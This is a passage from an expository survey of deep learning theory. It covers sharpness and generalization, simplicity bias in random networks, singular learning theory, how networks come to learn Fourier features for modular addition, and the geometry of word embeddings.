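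The copying network is a counterexample to the second claim. Its solutions (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) make identical predictions on every input, so they generalize equally well, although (10, 0.1) is about 50 times as sharp. In any ReLU network, we can similarly multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the function. Researchers have known since 2017 that such rescaling can make a solution arbitrarily sharp. So we can't use the sharpness at a particular set of weights to judge how well the function generalizes unless we also fix how the network divides its scale among the layers.

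Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) challenge the first claim in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* They studied deep linear networks with noisy labels, assuming that SGD picks the solution with the smallest gradient noise. They measured sharpness as the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues instead of the largest one. In their model, SGD finds the flattest solution only if the label noise is equal in all output directions. Otherwise it finds a sharper one, with no limit on how much sharper.

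For the two-coordinate copying example, with noise variances of 1.9375 and 0.0625, the two solutions compare as follows:

| Solution | Gradient noise (up to a constant) | Sum of curvatures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero residual weights | 4 | 8 |
| Fourth-root solution | 3.28 | 12.7 |

SGD moves towards the second solution, which is about 59% sharper than the flattest one. In one dimension, minimizing gradient noise and minimizing sharpness gave the same answer, which may be why people often treat them as the same.

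Xu and colleagues also trained nonlinear networks, including recurrent networks and transformers, and found that more unequal label noise led to sharper solutions. Switching from SGD to full-batch training stopped the drift towards sharpness. They warn against inferring a preference for flat or sharp solutions from whether sharpness rises or falls during a run. If training always ends at the same sharpness, then sharpness will rise in runs that start flatter and fall in runs that start sharper.

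This means that the effect of batch size depends on the noise in the data, so it may differ between tasks. This is consistent with the finding that smaller batches often lead to flatter solutions in image classifiers.

A more limited version of the flatness explanation survives the rescaling objection. We can make any function's weights sharper by rescaling them, but we can't always make them flatter. For example, if the true rule is y = cx, the network abx must have ab = c, so its sharpness a² + b² is at least 2|c|. By the 2/η rule, gradient descent can't settle on this function if the step size is greater than 1/|c|. For a given architecture, each function has a minimum sharpness that rescaling the weights can't change. A large step size can therefore exclude some functions altogether, as well as sharp implementations of the others.

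Excluding these functions improves generalization only if they are wrong for the data. With a step size of 0.5, for example, the network can learn y = x but can't settle on y = 3x, even if that is the correct rule. The 2021 paper by Cohen and colleagues does not claim that sharpness is connected to generalization. The central-flow paper notes that large steps are necessary for good generalization in some settings, but that the best results usually also require small batches. The full-batch limit on sharpness is therefore unlikely to fully explain good generalization.

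## Do networks favour simple functions, and simple in what sense?

One explanation of generalization is that simple functions take up far more of the weight space than complex ones, so almost any method of fitting the data will tend to find one. This explanation hardly involves the optimizer, although step size and gradient noise both affect which solution training reaches.

### Drawing weights at random

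Take a neuron with one input x, which is 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise. If we draw w and b independently from the same bell curve, the four possible functions have these probabilities:

| Function | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | b and w + b both negative | 3/8 |
| Always 1 | b and w + b both positive | 3/8 |
| Copy x | b negative, w + b positive | 1/8 |
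| Reverse x | b positive, w + b negative | 1/8 |

Each constant function is three times as likely as each of the others, because b affects the output on both inputs and so tends to make the outputs equal.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argued that large networks have a much stronger bias of this kind. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Loosely, if a function fixes K bits of the weights and leaves the rest free, a fraction 2^(−K) of all weight settings compute it. The argument leads to an upper bound on the probability of a function f:

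P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK + b)

The numbers a and b depend on the network but not on f. Under this bound, complex functions can't be common, though not every simple function has to be. The bound doesn't prove that a network is biased, so Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the bias directly.

They used Boolean functions with seven inputs, each 0 or 1. Such a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 128 possible input combinations, so there are 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The network had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and could compute almost all of them. If all the functions were equally likely, ten billion random draws of the weights would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. Instead, the r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), which is 1.1% for the first and one in 89,000 for the thousandth. Extrapolated to all 2^128 functions, this rule gives probabilities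 that span 39 orders of magnitude, but the samples confirm it only for the most common functions.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated it with Lempel–Ziv (LZ) complexity, which measures how well a standard compression method shortens a function's list of outputs. All the common functions had low LZ complexity.

### How strong the bias has to be

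A preference for simple functions may still be too weak to help, because there are about 2^K functions of complexity K. Suppose each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK). Their total probability is then proportional to 2^((1−α)K). If α = 1, every level of complexity is equally likely. If α = 0.9, the total probability of functions of complexity 100 is 32 times that of functions of complexity 50, and if α = 0.5, it is 34 million times as large.

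Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied the strength of the bias toward simple functions in a ten-layer tanh network by changing the standard deviation of its random weights. At a standard deviation of 1, all levels of complexity were about equally likely. At 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that random draws nearly always produced one.

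They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the 64 training examples perfectly, and choosing among these at random gives chance accuracy on the other 64. On simple targets, the networks with the larger initial weights made many more errors. On very complex targets, both versions did badly.

The initial weights also affect how training proceeds, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the bias of random networks. But Mingard and colleagues also made a prediction without using an optimizer. A function with error rate ε fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. They multiplied this by the probability of drawing functions of a given complexity, and the product matched the main trends in the trained networks' complexity for both weight scales and several training set sizes. In image classifiers trained on MNIST and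 CIFAR-10, larger initial weights also led to worse generalization, but those networks were too large for the full calculation.

### Does the optimizer matter?

SGD may find each function about as often as we would by drawing networks at random and keeping only those that fit the data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this by training between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment and counting how often each labelling of the test set appeared. They compared the counts with probabilities from a Gaussian process, a model of infinitely wide random networks. The counts and probabilities correlated closely for several architectures, optimizers and datasets, even though the probabilities of functions that fit the data varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. Changing the optimizer or batch size had smaller effects.

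However, the Gaussian process has a fixed kernel, so it can't learn features. In *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) describes the agreement as a property of wide networks that breaks down when they learn features.

A more direct test is guess-and-check, which draws random weights until a network fits the training data. A network with error rate ε fits n examples with probability of about e^(−εn). If random weights produce the correct function with probability p, then once n exceeds about ln(1/p)/ε, networks that fit the data but have error rates above ε are rarer than correct ones. With p = 10⁻³⁰ and ε = 0.1, that takes about 690 examples. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) develops this argument for functions that a narrow network can compute. Random wide networks produce these functions relatively often. The argument only limits the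 number of examples needed, and finding such a network could still take 10³⁰ guesses.

In 2023 Chiang and colleagues reported that guess-and-check, which samples random weights until a network fits the training data, generalized about as well as SGD when they compared networks with similar losses, after adjusting for weight size. They concluded that the architecture matters most and the optimizer has a secondary effect. This view is called the volume hypothesis, which holds that solutions that generalize well occupy most of the weight space that fits the data.

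Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of this similarity to the initial weights. They produced 2,000 small convolutional networks with each method, all of which fitted 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7:

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess-and-check | 82.8% |
| SGD, weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1, as in the 2023 study | 83.6% |
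| SGD, standard initialization | 96.3% |

Weights between −1 and 1 are large for these networks and produce large outputs. The loss is then tiny as soon as every example is classified correctly, so training nearly stops before it can widen the margin. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess-and-check, because multiplying a ReLU layer's weights by a positive constant doesn't change any classification.

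Peleg and Hein also found that wider networks generalized better with SGD but not with guess-and-check, so they attribute the benefit of width to the optimizer. Deeper networks generalized worse with both methods, which suggests that the architecture is responsible. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that, for simple models, guess-and-check generalizes worse with width, which fits these experiments, but better with depth. The effect of depth therefore seems to depend on the setting.

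Guess-and-check is practical only for very small datasets. A random labelling matches 16 binary labels with probability 1 in 65,536, but 600 labels from ten classes with probability 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) estimated what random drawing would find on larger datasets without waiting for a successful guess. They used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. How strongly the walk must avoid a combination shows how many networks have it. Every weight had to be +1 or −1, and the runs with 300 or 600 images took between 274 and 645 hours.

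The table gives the test accuracies for their basic convolutional network:

| Dataset | Training images | Random drawing | Full-batch gradient training | Mini-batch training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
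| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the dataset grows. This could explain why small guess-and-check experiments favoured SGD, while Yang and colleagues' study, which used more data, supported the volume hypothesis. But the conclusion depends on how we measure the gap. The ratio of errors grew on MNIST, where the randomly drawn network made 1.7 times as many errors as the network trained with full batches when there were 30 images, and 2.2 times as many when there were 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Random drawing explains a good deal of the generalization in these small networks, but gradient training was better in every comparison.

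### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory expresses the volume idea as a formula. It describes Bayesian learning, which gives every weight setting a probability instead of choosing one setting. After n examples, a setting's probability, called its posterior probability, is proportional to its initial probability times e^(−nL), where L is the setting's average loss per example.

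We compare two solutions by adding up the posterior over the weights near each. The total depends on how low the loss is and on how many nearby weights have almost the same loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC).

| Loss above its minimum | λ | How much V shrinks when ε is 100 times smaller |
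|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 10 times |
| a² + b² | 1 | 100 times |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 3.2 times |
| (ab − 1)² | 1/2 | 10 times |

In an ordinary model, λ is half the number of weights. Directions in which the loss rises unusually slowly, or not at all, make λ smaller. The last row is the copying network, which has two weights but a λ of only ½, because moving along the curve ab = 1 doesn't raise the loss. The solutions (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) therefore have the same λ, even though their sharpness is very different.

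With n examples, weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum still have a substantial posterior probability. Their volume is about n^(−λ), so the total posterior near a solution is proportional to e^(−nL) n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this total is the free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

The posterior concentrates where F is lowest. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) gives the full formula, which has smaller terms that we can ignore here.

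Suppose solution B's loss is 0.001 higher than solution A's, but its λ is 2 lower. The higher loss adds 0.001n to B's free energy, and the lower λ subtracts 2 log n.

| Examples n | 0.001n | 2 log n | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 13.8 | 370,000 to 1 for B |
| 20,000 | 20 | 19.8 | About even |
| 50,000 | 50 | 21.6 | 2 trillion to 1 for A |

The simpler solution B therefore dominates up to about 20,000 examples, and then the more accurate one takes over quite suddenly, so the simplicity bias here depends on the amount of data.

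### Estimating the LLC

We can't measure volumes directly in a network with millions of weights. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced an estimate based on random sampling. It starts at the trained weights w* and takes small gradient steps with added random noise, while a weak pull keeps the walk near w*. If the loss rises easily in most directions, the noise pushes the average loss far above its starting value. The estimate is

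λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss during the walk − loss at w*)

For example, with 10,000 examples and an average rise of 0.01, the estimate is about 10.9. The noise is set so that a single ordinary weight, with loss w², raises the average by (log n)/(2n), which gives the correct value of ½.

The LLC formula is simple, but the sampling it requires is difficult. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that nothing guarantees the sampler has converged, and that choosing its settings can take a lot of work when the true value is unknown. That paper gives an exact algorithm, but only for polynomials in two variables. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), the sampler's step size had to vary 300-fold across five experiments to keep the calculation stable. An LLC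 estimate is therefore more convincing if it stays about the same under different sampler settings.

### Does the LLC explain generalization?

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, doubts that the theory explains why networks generalize. The free energy formula shows that the posterior concentrates on solutions with low λ, but it doesn't show which functions have low λ or why they should be correct for real data. For example, the model f(x) = (3 + w³)x can represent any straight line through the origin. If the true line is y = 3x, the loss near the solution is proportional to w⁶ and λ is 1/6, while for any other line λ is ½. The model is biased towards y = 3x only because of how we wrote it. Skalse would instead explain generalization by showing that the map from weights to functions favours simple functions. This explanation would still face Sterkenburg and colleagues'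 objection that simple functions may not be the right ones.

*A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* replied that singular learning theory addresses a different question from the one many deep learning researchers ask, and that Skalse's alternative could count as part of the theory. Researchers could then study how the alternative relates to λ. The reply is reasonable, but it concedes that the free energy formula alone doesn't explain generalization.

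Another objection is that λ describes the limit of infinite data. Suppose the loss is w⁴ + 0.0001w². Very close to w = 0 the second term dominates, so λ is ½. But the first term dominates until the loss falls to about 10⁻⁸, so with fewer than about 100 million examples the posterior behaves as if λ were ¼. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that in networks with many weights, errors of this kind can be very large at realistic amounts of data. An LLC estimate from sampling may be more useful than the exact value, because it measures the loss at the scale of the actual dataset.

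The theory also describes the posterior, while developers train with SGD or similar optimizers. In a comment on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a defender of the theory linked its results to test error in practice only by presuming some relation between SGD and the posterior. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would sample from a posterior if the gradient noise were constant and equally strong in every direction, and the spread of that posterior would depend on the size of the noise.

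The noise in the copying network doesn't meet this condition. If all weights are equally likely at first, the posterior is spread evenly over the logarithm of a, so a is as likely to lie between 2 and 4 as between 1 and 2. SGD instead drifts to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), because its gradients are least noisy there. The posterior and SGD therefore give the same function but divide it differently between the layers.

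The dynamics are closer to the theory when the added noise is equally strong in every direction, as in the LLC sampler. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds that such noise pulls the weights towards more singular regions, where the loss stays flat in more directions, and that the pull becomes extremely strong near them. Training could find solutions with low λ this way, but the result doesn't cover ordinary SGD.

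### Five ways to be simple

*Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that any method of prediction corresponds to some measure of description length, so we can always call its preferences simple by some standard. The claim that networks favour simple functions is therefore informative only if we choose the measure first. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several measures in their seven-input network and found that they were correlated but not interchangeable. A few functions show how far apart they can be:

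| Function of seven bits | Shortest program | Share of outputs equal to 1 | Single-bit changes that flip the output | ANDs in the shortest OR of ANDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | Very short | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Are all the bits 1? | Very short | 0.8% | 1.6% | 1 |
| Copy the last bit | Very short | 50% | 14% | 1 |
| Is the number of 1s odd? | Very short | 50% | 100% | 64 |
| Typical random function | About 128 bits | About 50% | About 50% | Fewer than 64 |

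The parity function in the fourth row is simple by description length, but it has the highest possible sensitivity to changes in the input and the longest formula of this type. Parities are also hard to learn by gradient training, so for this function sensitivity and formula length are better guides to difficulty than description length. Measuring simplicity by frequency gives the same answer as measuring it by sensitivity, since a slowly varying function changes little when the input changes slightly. The function sin(1000x) has a short description, but a lazy network with spectral bias would learn it very slowly.

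We know most about the bias towards outputs that are nearly all 0 or nearly all 1. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that infinitely wide random networks have this bias and that it grows with the number of ReLU layers. But entropy is a crude measure of simplicity, because by that measure copying one input bit is as complex as a random function. LZ complexity must also miss some regularities that networks favour, since Valle Pérez and colleagues found that networks did well on some non-random functions with the highest possible LZ score.

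Weight size is another measure of simplicity, and in some networks it is closely related to description length. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied transformers that apply the same block repeatedly and whose weights have limited precision. For a function of complexity K, the smallest possible weight norm, suitably scaled, approaches K/log₂K as K grows, because each nonzero weight stores about log₂K bits through its position in the weight matrix. A function that needs a million-bit program would therefore need about 50,000 weights of the smallest allowed size.

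This result is about the best possible network, which training may not find, and it doesn't extend to random weights. Musat showed that if we draw all the weights independently in ever larger networks of this kind, either networks with small norms almost never appear, or almost all the networks never produce any output. A function can therefore have a small weight norm without being common among random networks. Mingard's 2025 thesis found that weight norm and how common a function is do agree in a simpler class of networks with discrete weights. There, the length of the shortest OR of ANDs that expresses a function determines its smallest weight norm, random weights strongly favour functions with short formulas, and weight decay strengthens this preference.

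Weight norm and the LLC also depend on how a network implements its function. In the copying network, (10, 0.1) has a much larger weight norm than (1, 1) but the same λ. Weight norm is probably the more relevant measure when training includes weight decay, which penalizes it directly. The LLC also depends on the data, because weights that don't affect the loss on the dataset don't add to it. The LLC is therefore useful for comparing solutions to one task, but it can't rank functions in general.

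### When simplicity hurts

A preference for simple functions causes trouble when the training data contain a shortcut, an easy feature that predicts the label in training but not always elsewhere. Shah and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 with two classes of paired images. One class paired a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and the other paired a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but the trained networks relied almost entirely on the digit. When the researchers shuffled the digits between classes, accuracy fell to about chance, even though the photographs still identified the class. Ordinary test data wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the digit predicts the class there too.

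*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that we should distrust a simple solution to a problem that engineers have failed to solve for decades. It proposes training a small, weak network first and treating surprisingly good performance as a sign that the data contain a shortcut. The method requires knowing roughly how hard the real task is, since a weak network will also do well on an easy task.

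The simplicity bias can also be too strong even when there is no shortcut. Teney and colleagues (2025) replaced ReLU with activation functions trained for particular tasks, producing networks that *Sometimes less is more* describes as biased towards complexity. These networks did better than ReLU networks on several kinds of task that have often been difficult for neural networks, including tabular data, regression and the modular arithmetic used to study grokking. On image tasks, however, the best trained activation functions were almost the same as the standard ones.

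## Can theory predict the features a network will end up with?

Theory can predict a network's features in a few cases where the task or the data have a strong symmetry. Small networks trained on modular addition learn waves, and the months of the year form a circle in word embeddings. For other networks, we have only general laws about the weights or activations of a layer, which hold only under limited conditions.

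### Adding numbers with waves

In modular addition, a network receives two whole numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. We can place the numbers around a circle, with a at the angle wa. Here w = 2πk/p, and the whole number k is the frequency. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, which a network can do by multiplying sines and cosines:

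cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A similar formula gives sin(w(a + b)). The network can then combine the two results into a score for each possible answer c, cos(w(a + b − c)). When p is prime, this score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other. For p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the correct answer is 2, and the scores are:

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
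|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

A single wave is enough in principle, but for large p the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the best wrong answer. When p = 113, the best wrong answer scores 0.998 at any one frequency, compared with 1 for the correct answer. Adding waves of several frequencies widens the gap, because they all peak together only at the correct answer.

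In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this algorithm in a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the pairs, and it learned to add the rest too. Its embedding, which turns each number into a list of 128 values, contained strong waves at only six frequencies. Later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. In 433 of the 512 hidden neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the neuron's variation.

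To test whether the network computes with the waves in its weights, Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. The output layer uses ten directions in the hidden activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Without these directions, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than assigning equal probability to all 113 answers. This is about as complete as an explanation of a trained network gets, but it came from analyzing the network after training and doesn't show why training produced waves.

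### Why each neuron learns one wave

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023), Morwani, Edelman and colleagues derived the waves from the margin alone. Their network has one hidden layer. Each neuron adds a number u_a for the first input a to a number v_b for the second input b, squares the sum, and multiplies the result by an output weight w_c for each possible answer c. With many possible answers, the margin is the smallest gap, across all examples, between the correct answer's score and the highest score of a wrong answer, again with the weights scaled to a fixed size.

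We can write u, v and w as sums of waves. A neuron's average contribution to the lead is then a sum over frequencies, and each frequency contributes the product of its amplitudes in u, v and w. Only the total squared amplitude is fixed. Say a neuron with all its amplitude at one frequency contributes 1. If it instead splits the total squared amplitude evenly between two frequencies, every amplitude shrinks by a factor of 1.41, each product of three amplitudes shrinks by a factor of 2.83, and the two products add up to only 0.71. A neuron therefore contributes most when it uses a single frequency.

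The theorem measures the size of the weights with the L₂,₃ norm, which takes the length of each neuron's weight vector, adds the cubes of these lengths and takes the cube root. It also requires at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons, or 448 when p = 113, and a dataset that contains every pair. Under these conditions, every network with the largest margin has only single-frequency neurons, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. Other networks fit all the pairs without this structure, but their margins are smaller.

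For p = 113, the theorem therefore predicts 56 frequencies, but Nanda and colleagues' transformer used five. If those five had equal strength, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, a margin of 0.48 per frequency. With all 56 at equal strength, the correct answer would score 56 and every wrong answer −0.5, a margin of about 1 per frequency. Using every frequency would roughly double the margin for the same total strength.

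The choice of norm may explain part of the discrepancy. In the squared network, a neuron's output grows with the cube of its length, so eight neurons of half the length produce the same output as one full-length neuron. The L₂,₃ norm is the same for both arrangements, but ordinary weight decay, which penalizes squared lengths, gives the eight neurons twice the penalty. It therefore favours fewer, larger neurons, which leaves fewer neurons to cover many frequencies. The transformer also has a different architecture and was trained on only some of the pairs, so the norm is at most a partial explanation.

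In Morwani and colleagues' experiments with p = 71, networks with squared activations trained with a small L₂,₃ penalty approached the largest possible margin, and nearly every neuron had a single frequency. In ReLU networks trained with an ordinary penalty, about 90% of a typical neuron's squared amplitude was at one frequency. The proof describes the best possible network as the penalty shrinks to zero. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find that network, so how close it came in these experiments is an empirical finding separate from the proof.

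The method also works for many groups beyond modular addition. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the ways to reorder five objects. Morwani and colleagues proved that for these groups, each neuron uses one irreducible representation, which is a building block of the group's symmetry. For modular addition, these building blocks are the waves.

### Which waves, and when

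When a network learns to add numbers modulo a prime p, the task doesn't determine which frequencies it will use. Multiplying every number by 3 modulo p keeps correct sums correct but turns a wave of one frequency into a wave of another. The usual encoding of the inputs also treats all numbers alike, so only the random initial weights or the random choice of training pairs can favour one frequency over another.

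He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked out how a neuron's initial weights determine which frequency it ends up with. The random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. Each frequency has one phase (the position of its peak) in the input weights and another in the output weights, and it grows fastest when the output phase is twice the input phase. Growth also speeds up as the frequency's component gets larger, so a small early lead becomes a large one. The frequency that starts with the best combination of size and phase comes to dominate the neuron.

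The theory covers squared activations and small initial weights. He and colleagues tested its predictions in a ReLU network with 512 hidden neurons and p = 23, trained on every pair. Each neuron learned one frequency, all 11 frequencies appeared, and the phases of neurons sharing a frequency were spread evenly around the circle.

ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|. Because the phases are evenly spread, the contributions from x should cancel across neurons. After training the network, He and colleagues tested this by replacing ReLU with other functions. The network remained perfectly accurate with |x| and x², but its accuracy fell to about 4%, roughly chance, with x and x³.

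Their formula also predicts that a squared network with evenly spread phases will have smaller false peaks in its scores at 2a and 2b. For a = 4 and b = 5 modulo 23, up to a common factor, the correct answer 9 scores 10.5, while 8 and 10 score 4.75 and every other answer scores −1. The network still answers correctly, but its features don't add up to the clean score in the table above.

When the input encoding weights frequencies unequally, the waves with the largest coefficients appear first, as in the earlier example with three waves. Kunin and colleagues also derived a lower bound on the waiting time for the next wave. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube of that wave's coefficient, so halving the coefficient makes the bound eight times as large if nothing else changes.

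In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) studies how much data a network needs to learn the waves. Early in feature learning, training separately increases an "energy" for each hidden neuron, which measures how strongly the neuron's output correlates with the labels. For modular addition with a squared activation, each peak of this energy corresponds to a single frequency. When p is odd, all the peaks have the same height, which is consistent with the argument that the task gives no frequency an advantage.

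These peaks remain when the network is trained on only a random sample of the pairs, if the sample contains on the order of p log p pairs. For p = 113, that is about 530 out of 12,769, ignoring an unknown constant factor. In Tian's experiments, the share of pairs that networks needed to generalize fell as p grew, roughly as predicted. With too few examples, the energy also has peaks that correspond to memorizing. When Tian trained networks on 20% of the pairs modulo 127, low learning rates led to waves even though the memorizing solution had higher energy, and a higher learning rate led to memorization.

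Neurons that climb the energy independently could all end up at a few frequencies. Tian shows that once some frequencies have been learned, the remaining error changes the energy so that it peaks only at the missing ones. This explains why wide networks tend to cover all the frequencies, but it makes the transformer's five frequencies harder to explain, and none of these theories for two-layer networks predicts that number.

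A correct prediction about features can also look wrong if we analyse the network in terms of the wrong variable. Networks trained on modular multiplication appear to use nearly all frequencies when we analyse them as functions of the input numbers, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that a one-layer transformer trained to multiply modulo 113 uses only a few frequencies when analysed as a function of the numbers' discrete logarithms.

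For example, the powers of 3 modulo 7 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, for exponents 0 to 5. To multiply 2 by 6, we add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up exponent 5, which gives 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 7 is therefore the same as adding exponents modulo 6. Someone who looked for waves only in the original order of the numbers would miss the pattern.

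### Word embeddings as matrix factorization

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. Methods such as word2vec learn embeddings from which words appear near each other in text. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur together within a short stretch of text, and let P_i and P_j be their separate probabilities. If the words were unrelated, P_ij would equal P_iP_j. In 2025 Karkada, Simon and colleagues showed that training of this kind approximately factorizes the matrix

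M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / (½(P_ij + P_iP_j))

It therefore looks for word vectors whose dot products reproduce the entries of M. An entry is zero for unrelated words and positive for words that appear together more often than chance. For moderate associations, it is close to log(P_ij/(P_iP_j)). If two words co-occur twice as often as chance, M_ij is 0.67 and the logarithm is 0.69, but if they co-occur ten times as often, the values are 1.64 and 2.30.

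The best factorization with d numbers per word uses the d strongest eigenvectors of M. Each eigenvector, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, supplies one coordinate for every word. If we fit the matrix by gradient flow from small weights, the strength s of a component with eigenvalue λ follows ds/dt = 2s(λ − s), up to the choice of time unit. The animal–plant and size modes in linear networks followed the same equation. The embedding therefore acquires its components one at a time, strongest first, and the corpus statistics determine what those components are.

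### Why analogies work

Word embeddings are famous for analogies such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains these analogies with a model in which hidden attributes of words affect how often the words appear together.

Suppose that each of the four words has two attributes, royalty r and gender g, and that r is +1 for king and queen and −1 for man and woman, while g is +1 for king and man and −1 for the other two. Suppose also that the attributes affect co-occurrence independently, so that

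M_ij = 0.5 r_i r_j + 0.2 g_i g_j

The eigenvectors of this matrix are the royalty and gender patterns, with eigenvalues 2 and 0.8, and the word vectors are:

| Word | Royalty component | Gender component |
|---|---|---|
| king | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| man | −0.71 | 0.45 |
| woman | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| queen | 0.71 | −0.45 |

Subtracting man from king and adding woman gives (0.71, −0.45), which is exactly the vector for queen. Early in training, when the embedding has only the royalty component, king and queen have the same vector, so the result is equally close to both.

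If each attribute multiplies the probability that two words appear together by its own factor, the effects add up only after we take logarithms. Korchinski and colleagues' model therefore explains why analogies work better with the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratios than with the ratios themselves. It also reproduces the finding that analogies improve and then level off as the embedding gains components.

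The attributes must be nearly independent. If royal women appeared in contexts that neither royalty nor gender explains, M would have a third component for the combination, and the sum would not give queen.

Analogies still work even when researchers delete from the corpus every co-occurrence of the word pairs in a relation, such as king with queen and man with woman. In the model, this happens because many other words carry the same attributes, so the royalty and gender components hardly depend on these particular pairs.

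### Why the months form a circle

Time of year varies continuously, unlike attributes such as gender that take a few separate values. In the activations of large language models, the twelve months lie roughly on a circle. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace this to a symmetry in text. How often two months appear together, relative to chance, depends almost only on the time between them.

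For a simple example, suppose that M is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each additional month of separation, counted the shorter way around the year. If we shift every month forward by one, the matrix stays the same. Its eigenvectors must then be waves around the year, since a wave keeps its form when we shift it. After we subtract the average vector, the components are as follows:

| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Share of the variation among months |
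|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.36 | 8% |
| 6 | 0.33 | 4% |

Every row except the last represents two components, a sine and a cosine with equal eigenvalues. The two strongest components are the sine and cosine that complete one cycle per year, and they place the months on a circle. The components with more cycles per year bend this circle into further dimensions.

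The same approach works for sequences that don't wrap around, such as historical years. Their components are also waves, but the sine and cosine no longer have equal strength, so the years lie on a curve with ripples instead of a circle. A linear function of the embedding can recover the year because the slow waves give its rough position and each faster wave adds precision. For places, which vary in two directions, similar waves let a linear function recover latitude and longitude.

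Karkada and colleagues compared the predicted curves with word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with the activations of large language models, and found that they matched closely. For months and years, the actual statistics fall off roughly exponentially with distance, so one adjustable number, the rate of decline, is enough to predict the whole shape.

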